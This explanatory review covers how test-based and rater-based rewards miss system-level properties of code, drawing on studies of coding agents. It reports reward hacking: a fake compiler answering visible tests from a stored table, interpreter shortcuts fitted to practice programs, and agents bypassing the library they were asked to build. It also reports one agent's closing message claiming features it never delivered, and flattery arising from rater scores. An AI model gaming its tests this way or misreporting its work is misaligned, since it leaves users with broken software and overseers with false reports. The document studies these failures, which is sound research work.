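The scores depend only on the rater's choices. If a property neither affects those choices nor correlates with anything that does, the scores contain no information about it.

Suppose a rater compares two ways of adding a refund feature to an invoice service. One answer calls the existing function that calculates tax, and the other copies that function's ten lines into the new code. Both give the right refund today, and the copy may be easier to read because everything is in one place. When the tax rules change a year later, a programmer updates the original function but misses the copy, and the company starts refunding the wrong amounts. An experienced rater might mark down the copied lines, but only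 if they can see the existing function.

Raters can also reward the wrong property when two are hard to tell apart. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the example of raters who struggle to distinguish a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing but false one. The score then gives too much weight to pleasing the user, so training produces flattery.

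### Tests as the reward

In test-based reinforcement learning, a program replaces the rater. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes the difference as learning taste from a learned judge versus learning judgment from a program. Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces output y, and R(y) the reward for it. To raise the average reward J, developers adjust the model's parameters in the direction

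∇J = E[ (R(y) − b) · ∇ log π(y) ].

This is the policy gradient. E is an average over the model's own outputs, ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes y more likely, and b is a baseline, often the average reward. If a passing output earns 1 and a failing one earns 0, the update makes passing outputs more likely and failing ones less likely. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* that this is next-token training on the model's own attempts, each weighted by its reward.

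Let L mean that an output passes its tests and S that it fits the system. Suppose training multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor m, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The probability of a good fit becomes

P(S) = [m · P(L and S) + P(S, not L)] / [m · P(L) + P(not L)].

When m is just above 1, the change in P(S) is proportional to P(L and S) − P(L)P(S), the covariance of passing and fitting. An unrewarded property therefore becomes more common if it tends to accompany passing, becomes less common if it tends to accompany failing, and otherwise doesn't change. As m grows, P(S) approaches P(L and S)/P(L), the share of passing outputs that fitted the system before training. In both cases below, the chance of passing starts at 0.5 and the chance of fitting at 0.3.

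| Case | Passes and fits | Passes, does not fit | Fits, does not pass | Neither | P(S) before | P(S) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit accompanies passing | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Fit accompanies failing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Suppose 30% of a model's outputs fit the wider system, so P(S) = 0.3, while 50% pass the tests and 20% do both. Outputs that pass are then more likely than average to fit, as might happen when a careful model writes code that both works and follows the project's conventions. Training on the tests until every output passes raises P(S) to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Further training can't raise it more, because every output now earns the same reward whether or not it fits.

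If outputs that fit the system fail the test more often than others do, P(S) drops from 0.3 to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, even though nobody rewarded a bad fit. In the invoice service, this could happen if the test for the tenth route calls it without logging in. An output that includes the login check would then fail the test, and training would make login checks rarer. A reward that required both L and S would push P(S) toward 1.

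Tsilivis and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers, regardless of length, made a model's answers longer because its long answers were more often correct. They trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples showed the running parity, and the rest gave only the answer. After next-token prediction, the model wrote out the steps a quarter of the time and was right when it did. Otherwise it guessed and was right half the time. Overall, 62.5% of its answers were correct, and 40% of those were long. Training on only the correct answers would therefore raise the share of long answers from 25% to 40%, and repeating the process would raise it further. In the experiments, the model's most likely answer grew from one token to 50, and accuracy rose to 100%.

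This result also limits what we can conclude from the globality barrier. A reward for the final answer was enough to teach parity, because the model had already seen worked examples and sometimes imitated them. For system-level properties of software, the corresponding questions are how often a model already produces a design that fits the system, and whether such designs pass the check more often than others.

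### When the proportions change

The worked example assumes that training doesn't change the relative probabilities of passing outputs, so if one was twice as likely as another before training, it is still twice as likely afterward. Real training can violate this assumption because all outputs depend on the same parameters, and an update that favors one also shifts others.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that training can concentrate probability on outputs that were already likely and reduce variety. In the case where P(S) rose to 0.4, suppose the passing outputs that don't fit are all one standard solution with probability 0.3, while those that fit well are many different solutions with a total probability of 0.2. If training settles on the single most likely passing output, P(S) falls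 to 0 instead.

Researchers also disagree about whether this kind of training adds new abilities or mainly makes existing ones more reliable. According to Tu and colleagues, many reported gains shrink when the original model gets as many attempts as the trained one, which suggests that training mainly improved reliability. But they also cite long training runs that led to solutions the original model did not produce when sampled. If training can create new kinds of solution, the four starting probabilities no longer determine the final P(S).

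More broadly, they criticize the reward for ignoring harms such as a model becoming less willing to admit ignorance. On one set of factual questions, V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, left 480 unanswered. R1, which DeepSeek developed from V3 with reinforcement learning, left only 81. Other unrewarded properties can improve, and R1's stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy than V3's was. Reinforcement learning is also not always responsible for a drop in unanswered questions. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba left 2,492 questions unanswered, and a version trained only to imitate worked reasoning left 76.

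### Faults that appear after the episode

An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the request to the final score. In test-based training on code, it usually ends when the tests have run. The total reward for an episode of length T is

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T,

and a fault that appears after step T adds no term to this sum. An agent that copies the tax calculation earns the full reward, because the refund is correct when the tests run. Regression tests catch old features that the change breaks immediately, but the copied lines cause no error until the tax rules change.

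Developers could lengthen the episode by giving the agent a later task in the same repository, such as updating the tax rate, and rewarding success on that task too. The total reward would then reflect the fault, but credit assignment, which means working out which earlier decision caused the result, would be harder. In the basic policy gradient, the same factor R(y) − b multiplies every token of an attempt. If an agent makes 100 design decisions and one of them causes the later failure, the update makes all 100 less likely. Training can separate the bad decision from the other 99 only by comparing many attempts, and each longer attempt takes more compute.

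Faults that appear late can still influence training, but more slowly. Wang and Huang cite a workflow documented by Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. People record an agent's failures in instruction files, and developers periodically use the accumulated corrections in training. This works for faults that somebody notices and traces back to the agent.

### Paying for measurable work

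Economists had studied a similar problem in employment long before. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled an employee who divides effort among several tasks, while the employer can measure only some of the results. In a simple version, the employee puts effort t₁ into a measurable task and t₂ into an unmeasurable one. The employee's expected pay minus the personal cost of the work is

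α·t₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂),

where α is the bonus per unit of measured work, β is the fixed wage and C is the cost of the total effort. (The full model also subtracts an amount for the risk of an uncertain wage, which here does not depend on effort.) Moving an hour from t₂ to t₁ costs the employee nothing and earns α. Any positive bonus therefore draws all the effort away from the unmeasurable task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure one task well. They also analyze the case where the employer doesn't measure how an asset's value changes over time. A worker paid by the piece may produce more while neglecting the machine,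 much as a model rewarded for passing tests may deliver features while making the code base harder to change.

Tasks do not always compete for effort. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarizes it, two tasks are substitutes if working on one makes it harder to work on the other, and complements if working on one makes the other easier. A bonus for a measurable task can therefore help an unmeasured complement, just as rewarding passed tests raises P(S) when outputs that pass also tend to fit.

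Wang and Huang apply the model to AI training. They assume that a system has a fixed amount of effort and behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of qualities. The reward adds weight to the qualities that are evaluated, while the others count only as far as the system has absorbed the developers' actual goals. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the reward covers one of them and supplies half of the system's motivation, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The weights are then 1 and 0.5, so the system maximizes its weighted sum by putting 80% of its effort into the rewarded quality and 20% into the other. The developers would want an even split.

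They also argue that coverage shrinks as systems grow. An agent with T tools has T(T − 1)/2 pairs of tools that might interact, or 45 pairs for ten tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², the share of these interactions that gets evaluated tends toward zero. This argument assumes that every interaction needs its own evaluation, which uses at least some minimum amount of the budget. Checking a general rule can take much less effort. For example, a short program can confirm that all the routes in a service require a login, however many there are.

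The analogy with an employee is weakest where it depends on effort. The employee has limited time and prefers less work, but a model is not paid and has not been shown to be averse to effort. Training also changes what the model can do, so practice on tests could improve its grasp of software in general, including properties that no test covers. Limits on answer length or task time do create a trade-off, but Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort spent on one quality can improve a related one that is not evaluated.

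The fixed-wage remedy does not work for models either. An employee on a fixed wage may still work carefully out of habit or professional pride, but if every output of a model receives the same reward, R(y) − b is always zero and the policy gradient leaves the parameters unchanged. The model keeps the tendencies it learned in earlier stages of training, including any it learned from badly designed code.

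## What agents build when they can run the tests

A coding agent often has a test suite it can run. It writes some code, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again. In the Microsoft experiment, Ma and colleagues gave the same assignment to agents with and without tests to measure how this loop affects what they build.

The agents had to reproduce the behavior of a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of interface components. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and move between cells with the arrow keys. The original is about 5,800 lines of code for React, a framework for building web pages. The agents' version had to be written in Angular, a different framework, as a library that other programmers could use in their own applications. The instructions called for reusable building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos".

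Both agents ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the other with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each agent did the assignment three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs. In the first condition, it had no tests. In the second, it could run 222 tests of the table's behavior and was advised to use them as "a development aid, not as the goal". In the third, it had the same tests without this advice and was told to stop once the tests passed and it had covered what the task required. The agents saw the name of each test and whether it passed, but not its code.

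The tests needed a demo, a small application that shows the table in a browser, because a table component does nothing visible on its own. The agents that used the tests built their own demos.

| Agent | Condition | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No tests | 177, 165, 189 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests as an aid | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 |
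| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests, looser instructions | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No tests | 148, 166, 173 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests as an aid | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests, looser instructions | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

With tests available, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The exception was a GPT-5.5 run that opened the test tool's help page, never ran the tests, and finished in about nine minutes with a score of 161.

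Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo used the library's code for the sorting, selection, resizing and keyboard navigation that the tests covered. Sometimes the demo never called the library's code for a function because the agent had written a second copy inside the demo. In other cases the library had no code for the function. At least one of these faults appeared in two of Claude's six runs with tests and in five of GPT-5.5's six. One GPT-5.5 run delivered no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, but the agent's closing message listed sorting, selection and resizing as implemented.

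To confirm the audit, the researchers disabled pieces of library code and reran the tests, a method called ablation. In one GPT-5.5 run, they replaced the library's resizing function with one that does nothing, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. The same change in a Claude run broke 12 of the 29. Ablation changed no test results in any of the 12 cases of unused library code. Tests failed in all three comparison cases, where the demo did use the library.

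A programmer who installed the GPT-5.5 library would therefore get resizing code that the 222 tests never ran. Whether the library supplies the tested behavior depends on how the demo and the library are connected, so it is a system-level property, and each test passes either way.

Even when Claude kept the library in use, it left out other things the tests did not cover. In all three runs where it did not have the tests, it included the file needed to publish the library as a package and wrote 10 or 11 files of its own unit tests. It did neither in the six runs where it had the tests. Part of this difference arose because Claude chose different build tools when it had the tests.

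### How much the experiment can support

Access to the tests did improve the product. In four Claude runs with tests, the demo used the library for all four functions and passed all 222 tests, compared with 165 to 189 in runs without them. Claude also worked much longer with tests, 65 to 221 minutes instead of 17 to 27. GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores measure the demos and provide little information about the libraries.

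A correct library, shown through a demo, would pass all the tests, but none of them checked that the demo used the library. That check would have been easy to add, since Ma and colleagues' own audit runs as a short program. The agents neglected this requirement even though it was written in their instructions.

The comparison with the first condition is weaker than it looks because only the agents with tests needed a demo. None of the runs without tests delivered a demo that the test suite could use, so the researchers wrote one for each library and made it call the library's code. This made it almost inevitable that they would report no bypassed libraries in this condition. One of these Claude libraries had no code for arrow-key navigation, and the audit still recorded no fault there. The handmade demos also affected the scores. One run's score fell from 170 to 148 after the researchers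 removed behavior that its demo had supplied for the library. A better comparison would ask some agents for a demo without giving them tests. If those agents also put the table's behavior in the demo, the cause would be the need for a demo rather than the tests.

Each condition had only three runs, so differences between conditions may be due to chance. Claude bypassed the library twice, both times under the looser instructions, but if the wording made no difference, two failures would still both fall in that group one time in five. GPT-5.5 was more consistent, bypassing the library in all five runs in which it used the tests, including two where the instructions said that passing them was not the goal.

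The agents neglected some parts of the library more than others. Keyboard navigation stayed in the library in 10 of the 11 runs with an agent-built demo. The assignment asked for navigation as a directive, which a programmer attaches to a page element, and for sorting and selection as services, which the demo has to call. Ma and colleagues suggest that this difference may matter, but they did not test it. If they are right, the agents put code wherever was most convenient for passing the tests, which was sometimes the library.

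The paper leaves the role of training open. Every condition used the same two trained models, so the results don't isolate the effect of training. A model might have concentrated on the tests simply because they were the clearest definition of success it had.

Ma and colleagues propose a broader explanation, that agents lack the habit of trying out their work as a user would. Without access to the tests, the agents relied on unit tests, which don't reproduce a user's clicks and key presses. One considered testing in a browser, decided that its unit tests were enough, and missed 33 behaviors. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) found more variation among other models on other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran its finished program from start to finish in every trial, GPT-5 in 53%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in none.

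### Visible and hidden tests

Larger studies show an agent some tests, hide others, and compare its results on the two sets. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 programming tasks, from a 1,500-line parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine those features. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test may need all three in one query.

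Almost all the agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but often much lower on the hidden ones. The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size was only a rough predictor (R² = 0.21). One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Its grouping code could not find columns that its joining code had produced, because the agent had written each feature separately with no shared record of the columns.

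Unlike the visible tests, the hidden tests are new to the agent and also combine features. Suppose each of three features works on 70% of new inputs. If they fail independently, a query that needs all three will work about 34% of the time (0.7³), which is very close to the database's actual score. The features could each fail this often on new inputs despite the perfect visible score, because the agent could keep revising the code until the visible tests passed. Hidden tests of single features would show how much of the gap comes from combining them. The missing columns show a failure to fit parts together, but the overall gap doesn't show how common such failures are.

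Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. The average gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, although that task has only 11 hidden tests. The gap grew by 25 points on a C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Missing feedback therefore explains some of the failures, but other combinations stayed difficult even when the agent could test them.

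SpecBench reports a purer case of missing coverage in a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built with a different test suite, under human supervision. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled over 97% of the valid programs that combined features. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The test suite used to build it contained only valid programs.

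*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large comparison, covers engineering more broadly. It gave 14 models 26 tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. On its scale, 0 is the starting solution and 100 is an estimate of what is achievable. On 21 of the tasks, the same submissions scored an average of 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases the agents had been given. The difference was 14.5 points for the best model, Claude Fable 5.2.

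The gap averaged about 11 points when the hidden cases came from the same source as the visible ones, and 24 when they differed by design. Hidden cases can also be harder, so on a task about designing concrete buildings, the researchers compared the agents' gap with the gap for the best-known designs. The agents' gap was larger, but about half of the excess was associated with building size, which counted for more in the hidden set.

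Cole and colleagues gave agents another hour to work on finished solutions to two of the tasks, and in some runs told them to validate every change on the visible cases. Agents told to do this kept the original solution more often, but their hidden scores were no better. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), it added shortcuts for the practice programs and measured its progress on those same programs, so rerunning the check couldn't reveal that other programs were still slow. The researchers mention training that rewards passing visible tests as one possible explanation for this kind of fitting, but they have not tested it.

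The gap between visible and hidden test scores can be far larger when few cases are visible. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements and two example cases. The resulting agents that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples averaged 9.9 on hidden cases. The hidden cases deliberately covered requirements that the examples left out, so the low average mostly reflects the coding agents' neglect of written instructions that no example illustrated. With more examples, the scores changed but stayed low.

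In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a strong agent with precise specifications passed the hidden tests on every task, but its own tests were less complete. They all still passed after the researchers planted a fault that tied certain records to a login session instead of to the user. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared agents extending agent-written code with agents extending human-written code. In both cases, showing the agents tests of existing behavior raised their success rate by 4 to 5 percentage points. The tests protected old features and revealed names and conventions that later work relied on.

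### How this differs from cheating

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden scores "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. The label covers very different behavior. In one run on the C compiler task, an agent used an existing compiler to compute the right output for every visible test and stored the answers in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program and returned the stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the program managing the run kept the version with the higher visible score.

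The agent that built the database with the missing columns used no such trick. It had tried to implement every feature, and Zhao and colleagues say the failure was not deliberate. They sorted the generated programs by type of failure and found that deliberate exploits were rare and that features failing to work together were much more common.

Cheating probably doesn't account for the whole gap in Cole and colleagues' results. Of 896 software submissions, 134 passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads. The researchers reviewed all 2,912 runs, including those outside software, and found deliberate attempts to exploit the scoring in 38. Even if all 38 were among the 134 submissions, 96 would remain with no identified attempt to cheat.

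An agent's intent is hard to establish, and researchers differ on what they count as cheating. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists code specialized to visible tests separately from tampering with the tests or the program that runs them, but counts both as reward hacking. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports confirmed violations separately from unearned passes where the evidence of deliberate exploitation was too weak to confirm a violation.

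In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the agents wrote code that really sorted the table's rows and resized its columns, but the code was often in the wrong place. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent said it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the test setup), which suggests that it was knowingly aiming at the tests. But its closing message described the component library as complete, and Ma and colleagues raise the possibility that the agent did not recognize what was missing. Standard defenses against cheating would not have helped in either case, because the agents could not read the tests' code and a correct library would have passed every test.

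## Code changes that pass their checks and damage the repository

The agents in Ma and colleagues' experiment wrote a new library. Programmers more often change existing software, where new code has to be consistent with thousands of lines other people wrote. A change can do what the user requested, pass its tests and still conflict with that older code.

Mothukuri and Parizi searched for such contradictions in the 336 pieces of code that their two models from 2024 wrote, and found 67 structural failures. The tasks came from past changes to ten open-source projects. They also ran four kinds of existing check on the same code. Type checkers, which catch errors such as passing text where a function takes a number, caught two of the 67 failures. Tests, security scanners and searches for suspicious text patterns caught none.

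Each detector looks for a mismatch in a map of the repository. The detector for missing login checks, which would flag the tenth route in the invoice service, found no cases. Although it examines groups as small as four routes, it flags a missing check only when at least 90% of the routes in the group have one, so it can't flag anything in a group of fewer than ten. If one of nine invoice routes were unguarded, for example, only 8/9 of them, or 89%, would have the check. The detector also ignores unguarded routes that only read data, even if they show customers' invoices to people who aren't logged in. Finding no cases is therefore weak evidence that such faults are rare.

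Other detectors did find faults. One looks for settings that the code reads without a fallback value but that no configuration file declares, and it found 12. Another looks for disagreements between files, such as one file calling a field "user_name" while another reads "username". It found 18, all in code by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The largest category, with 29 failures, includes functions that are supposed to return a value but return nothing on some paths. A reviewer can spot this fault by reading one function, so the total of 67 overstates the number of system-level faults. The count of 65 failures that existing tools missed partly reflects the study's design, because Mothukuri and Parizi wrote their own detectors mainly for problems those tools don't cover.

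The failure rate was 44.6% on the ten cross-cutting tasks and 13% to 16% on the others. These rates must be the number of failures per piece of code, not the share of pieces that failed, because only 42 of the 336 pieces (12.5%) contained any failure, which is lower than any of the rates. One bad piece can contribute several failures.

Mothukuri and Parizi varied how much of the repository the models saw. With only the task description, the models produced 8 failures in 96 pieces of code, and with a few files from the same directory, they produced 17 in 96. With ten files selected by a search, they produced 24 in 72, and with the files the task required, they produced 18 in 72. Undeclared settings disappeared in the last condition, but failures in the category that includes missing return values rose from none to eight. The comparison is rough because the mix of models and tasks also changed.

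The detectors found far more failures, 1,152 in total, in 35 of the 43 AI-generated repositories that Mothukuri and Parizi collected from the internet. In one repository, a web application read a Google Maps key that no file declared. Developers usually keep such keys out of public repositories and set them on the server, so some of these failures may not affect the running software. Mothukuri and Parizi did not run the detectors on comparable human-written projects, so we can't tell from the total whether AI makes these mistakes more often than people do.

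### What maintainers reject

A contributor proposes a change to a project by submitting a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it or ask for revisions. The maintainer can consider how the change fits the project, including things that nobody has written a detector for.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. METR, which evaluates AI models, took the changes from attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (bug reports or requests that users filed with a project). A change passes if hidden tests confirm that it resolves the issue and that existing behavior still works.

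The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for how strict and inconsistent reviewers can be. The same maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, so METR counted 68% as a perfect score. On this adjusted scale, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

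When maintainers rejected a change, they chose among three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to resolve the issue. Damage to other code is a system-level fault, while failure to resolve the issue means that the tests were too weak. Poor code quality can be local or system-level, since a reviewer can spot a long-winded function by reading it but needs to know the rest of the project to tell that a change ignores its conventions. The rejections therefore show that tests miss a great deal, but not how much of it is system-level.

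Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. METR expects better prompting to fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and its main improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. The human versions of the changes averaged only about 17 lines, which leaves little room for large design mistakes.

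Tests can also reject good changes. In *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), Jiang, Huang and colleagues examined 900 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 at 100 issues from the same benchmark. They judged that in 40 of the 243 failures (16.5%), the change was plausible and the test too rigid. For example, one model stored the maximum length of a text field as text instead of a number. The web page was identical, but the test required a number. METR's maintainers found an acceptable change among the failures less often, for one of the 27 issues they checked.

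Many of the real failures involved parts of a project that had to change together. In Astropy, a library for astronomers, Claude added a way to write tables with extra header rows but didn't update the code that reads tables. That code still started reading data at the old line, so Astropy could not read the new files. In Django, a framework for websites, the task was to add an option to every kind of database constraint. The models changed the kinds defined in the main module but not one defined in a separate module for a particular database.

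In a third case, GPT-5 copied more than 100 lines from another library into a project, whereas the human developers had put a small wrapper around the existing function. Like the duplicated tax calculation in the invoice service, the copy won't receive later corrections to the original.

Jiang and colleagues sorted the failures by the stage of work at which they began. An incomplete or mistaken strategy caused 37%, the largest group, while failing to find all the places that needed a change caused only 7%. These percentages don't show whether locally checkable or system-level properties are harder for the models, because a strategy can fail by omitting a special case in one function or by overlooking another file. The study also covers only faults that the tests detected. A change like Claude's would pass in a project with no test that writes a table and reads it back.

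### When an agent builds on its own changes

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified start every task from code that developers wrote, but an agent that works on a project for months builds on its own earlier changes. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two situations using a new benchmark, SWE-Maintain. Each of its 100 episodes, drawn from 50 Python repositories, has three tasks in the order the developers originally did them.

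An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once from its own. The instructions and tests are the same both times, and the agent never sees the tests. Pan and colleagues ran five coding systems with each of two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

Agents often damaged the code even when they started from the developers' version. They solved about 46% of the later tasks on average, but they both solved the task and kept the tests from earlier tasks passing in only 34% of attempts. The starting code had passed all those earlier tests, so the agents' changes must have caused the failures. About a quarter of the changes that solved the new task broke something that had worked before.

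This rate is some evidence against the training hypothesis, which predicts that models do comparatively well at preserving old behavior because some training rewards it. The prediction could still hold if agents do even worse at properties that no training check covers, but Pan and colleagues didn't measure any such properties. Another possible explanation is that these two models' training included few regression tests.

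Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks when they started from their own earlier changes than when they started from the developers' code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The gap grew to 14.0 points if all earlier tests also had to pass. All ten combinations of system and model did worse when starting from their own changes. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because on the first task, where both attempts started from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction.

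In 68% of the pairs, the agent's own starting code already failed some of the earlier tests. Only 1.9% of the attempts that started from such code ended with all tests passing. The agents couldn't see the failing tests, and nobody had asked them to repair old faults.

Pan and colleagues describe how one of these faults spread in unidiff, software that reads files listing changes to code. An agent had to make unidiff accept the same content as a string of text. The agent split the text into lines but lost the characters that mark where each line ends, so the change failed its tests. The next task was to accept text in a second place. The agent solved it when starting from the developers' code, but when starting from its own code, it reused the faulty splitting step and failed again.

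Much of this inherited damage comes from tasks the agents never solved. An agent starts the second task of an episode with code that fails the earlier tests exactly when it failed the first task, which happened more than half the time. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. A company would probably notice many of these failures before assigning more work.

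Any harm from changes that pass their checks would have to show up in the other 647 pairs, where the agent's own code passed every earlier test. In those pairs, the disadvantage of starting from the agent's own code disappeared. Agents solved the new task and kept all earlier tests passing in 56.6% of attempts from their own code and 54.3% from the developers'. Pan and colleagues then removed tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved, and a few they couldn't check. The success rate from the agents' own code was then 2.7 points higher, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points lower to 6.1 points higher.

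The study concludes that agent-written code that keeps earlier tests passing is as good a starting point as the developers' own code. The evidence is weaker when the only measure is whether the agent solved the new task. On that measure, the agents' code was 1.1 points behind, with an interval from 3.8 points behind to 1.6 ahead, so a small disadvantage is still possible.

One of their examples shows how such a cost can arise. The first task was to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has the xrange function. The project's developers defined a replacement once for the whole file. The agent changed only the uses of xrange that the task exercised, and it passed the tests for the first two tasks. Code that the developers added later used xrange elsewhere in the file, and on the third task 8 of 10 tests failed because the name was undefined. The example is slightly artificial,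 because the added code was written for the developers' version of the file. A programmer working with the agent's version would have seen the error when they first ran the new code.

Three tasks may be too few for such problems to accumulate. Building on its own changes lowered an agent's score by an average of 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third. Even the best combination of system and model stayed correct throughout only 24% of episodes. It solved 52% of first tasks and, when starting from the developers' code, 44.5% of later tasks with all earlier tests still passing. If success on each task were independent, about 10% of its episodes would be fully correct (0.52 × 0.445²). The actual rate is higher, probably because some repositories are easier than others, so successes cluster.

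### Behavior that the tests don't cover

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat older models and found that agent-written code did hinder later work even when it passed the existing tests. Using a method they call CodeThread, the researchers removed the bodies of selected functions from a repository and asked an agent to write new ones. They kept the new version only if it passed every test the original passed. An agent then tried to resolve a real issue in the repository, once with the human version of those functions and once with the agent's.

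Across four models and four benchmarks, the models resolved fewer issues when they built on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark with long changes across several files. In the other four comparisons, the models did as well or better with agent-written code, though two of these were based on the same 16 issues.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. The simple average of Patel and colleagues' 16 results is a drop of 3.8 points, at the edge of the range consistent with Pan and colleagues' data on solving the new task. A true drop of two or three points would be compatible with both. Patel and colleagues' method may also exaggerate the drop, because they discarded any rewritten function that already resolved the later issue, and those cases would have counted in favor of the agents'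 code. Patel and colleagues also ran each attempt only once and had no measure of chance variation like Pan and colleagues' first task.

A model resolved 454 issues when it started from one version of the code but not the other. In 64% of these cases, it succeeded with the human-written version rather than the agent-written one. To find out what made agent-written code harder to build on, the study tested whether standard measures of maintainability could predict which version would lead to success. Cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a function), nesting, length and the number of operations in the rewritten functions made no detectable difference.

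The clearest sign of trouble in the rewritten code was a change in how it handled invalid input or errors. When the agent made such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. Suppose a function in the invoice service looks up a customer and stops with an error if the customer doesn't exist. An agent rewrites it to return an empty result, and all the tests pass because none of them looks up a missing customer. Later, someone adds a feature that relies on the error to stop an invoice from going out, and the service starts sending invoices with no name or address.

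This kind of fault is system-level only because nobody wrote down what the function should do. If its contract had required an error when a customer is missing, a reviewer could have caught the change by reading the function alone.

Changed error handling explains only part of the gap. Patel and colleagues used a language model as a judge, and it traced the failing test to such a change in about 21% of the cases it examined. Their full statistical model, which included issue difficulty and the amount of code the agent added, had only modest predictive power.

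Both studies used agents for the follow-on work, so neither can show how hard the code would be for a person to change. People may struggle more than agents with complicated or unfamiliar code.

### Rising complexity

Other researchers measure the structure of agent-written code directly. Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, had a team of agents write five applications, each from four increasingly demanding descriptions. The researchers used a tool to count "code smells", patterns that often indicate poor design, such as two components that depend on each other. The number of architectural smells was strongly correlated with the number of lines of code (rank correlation 0.94).

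Zhu and colleagues call this a law that quality falls as volume grows, but they correlated program size with the total number of code smells. If every program had one smell per hundred lines, that correlation would be perfect even though quality stayed the same. They also had no human-written applications for comparison. Each description asked for a complete application, so the study may compare separate programs of different sizes rather than the decay of one program over time.

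Studies of real repositories can follow the same code before and after a team starts using agents. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed data on more than 500 open-source repositories that had adopted agents. They compared those with instruction files for AI tools, such as coding standards or architecture descriptions, to those without. Adoption raised the number of commits by 28% to 38% whether or not a repository had such files.

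Among repositories where agents were the first AI tool, cognitive complexity, a measure that penalizes nested logic, rose by 53% without instruction files and by 27% with them. Automatic warnings about the code increased 1.7 times as much without the files as with them.

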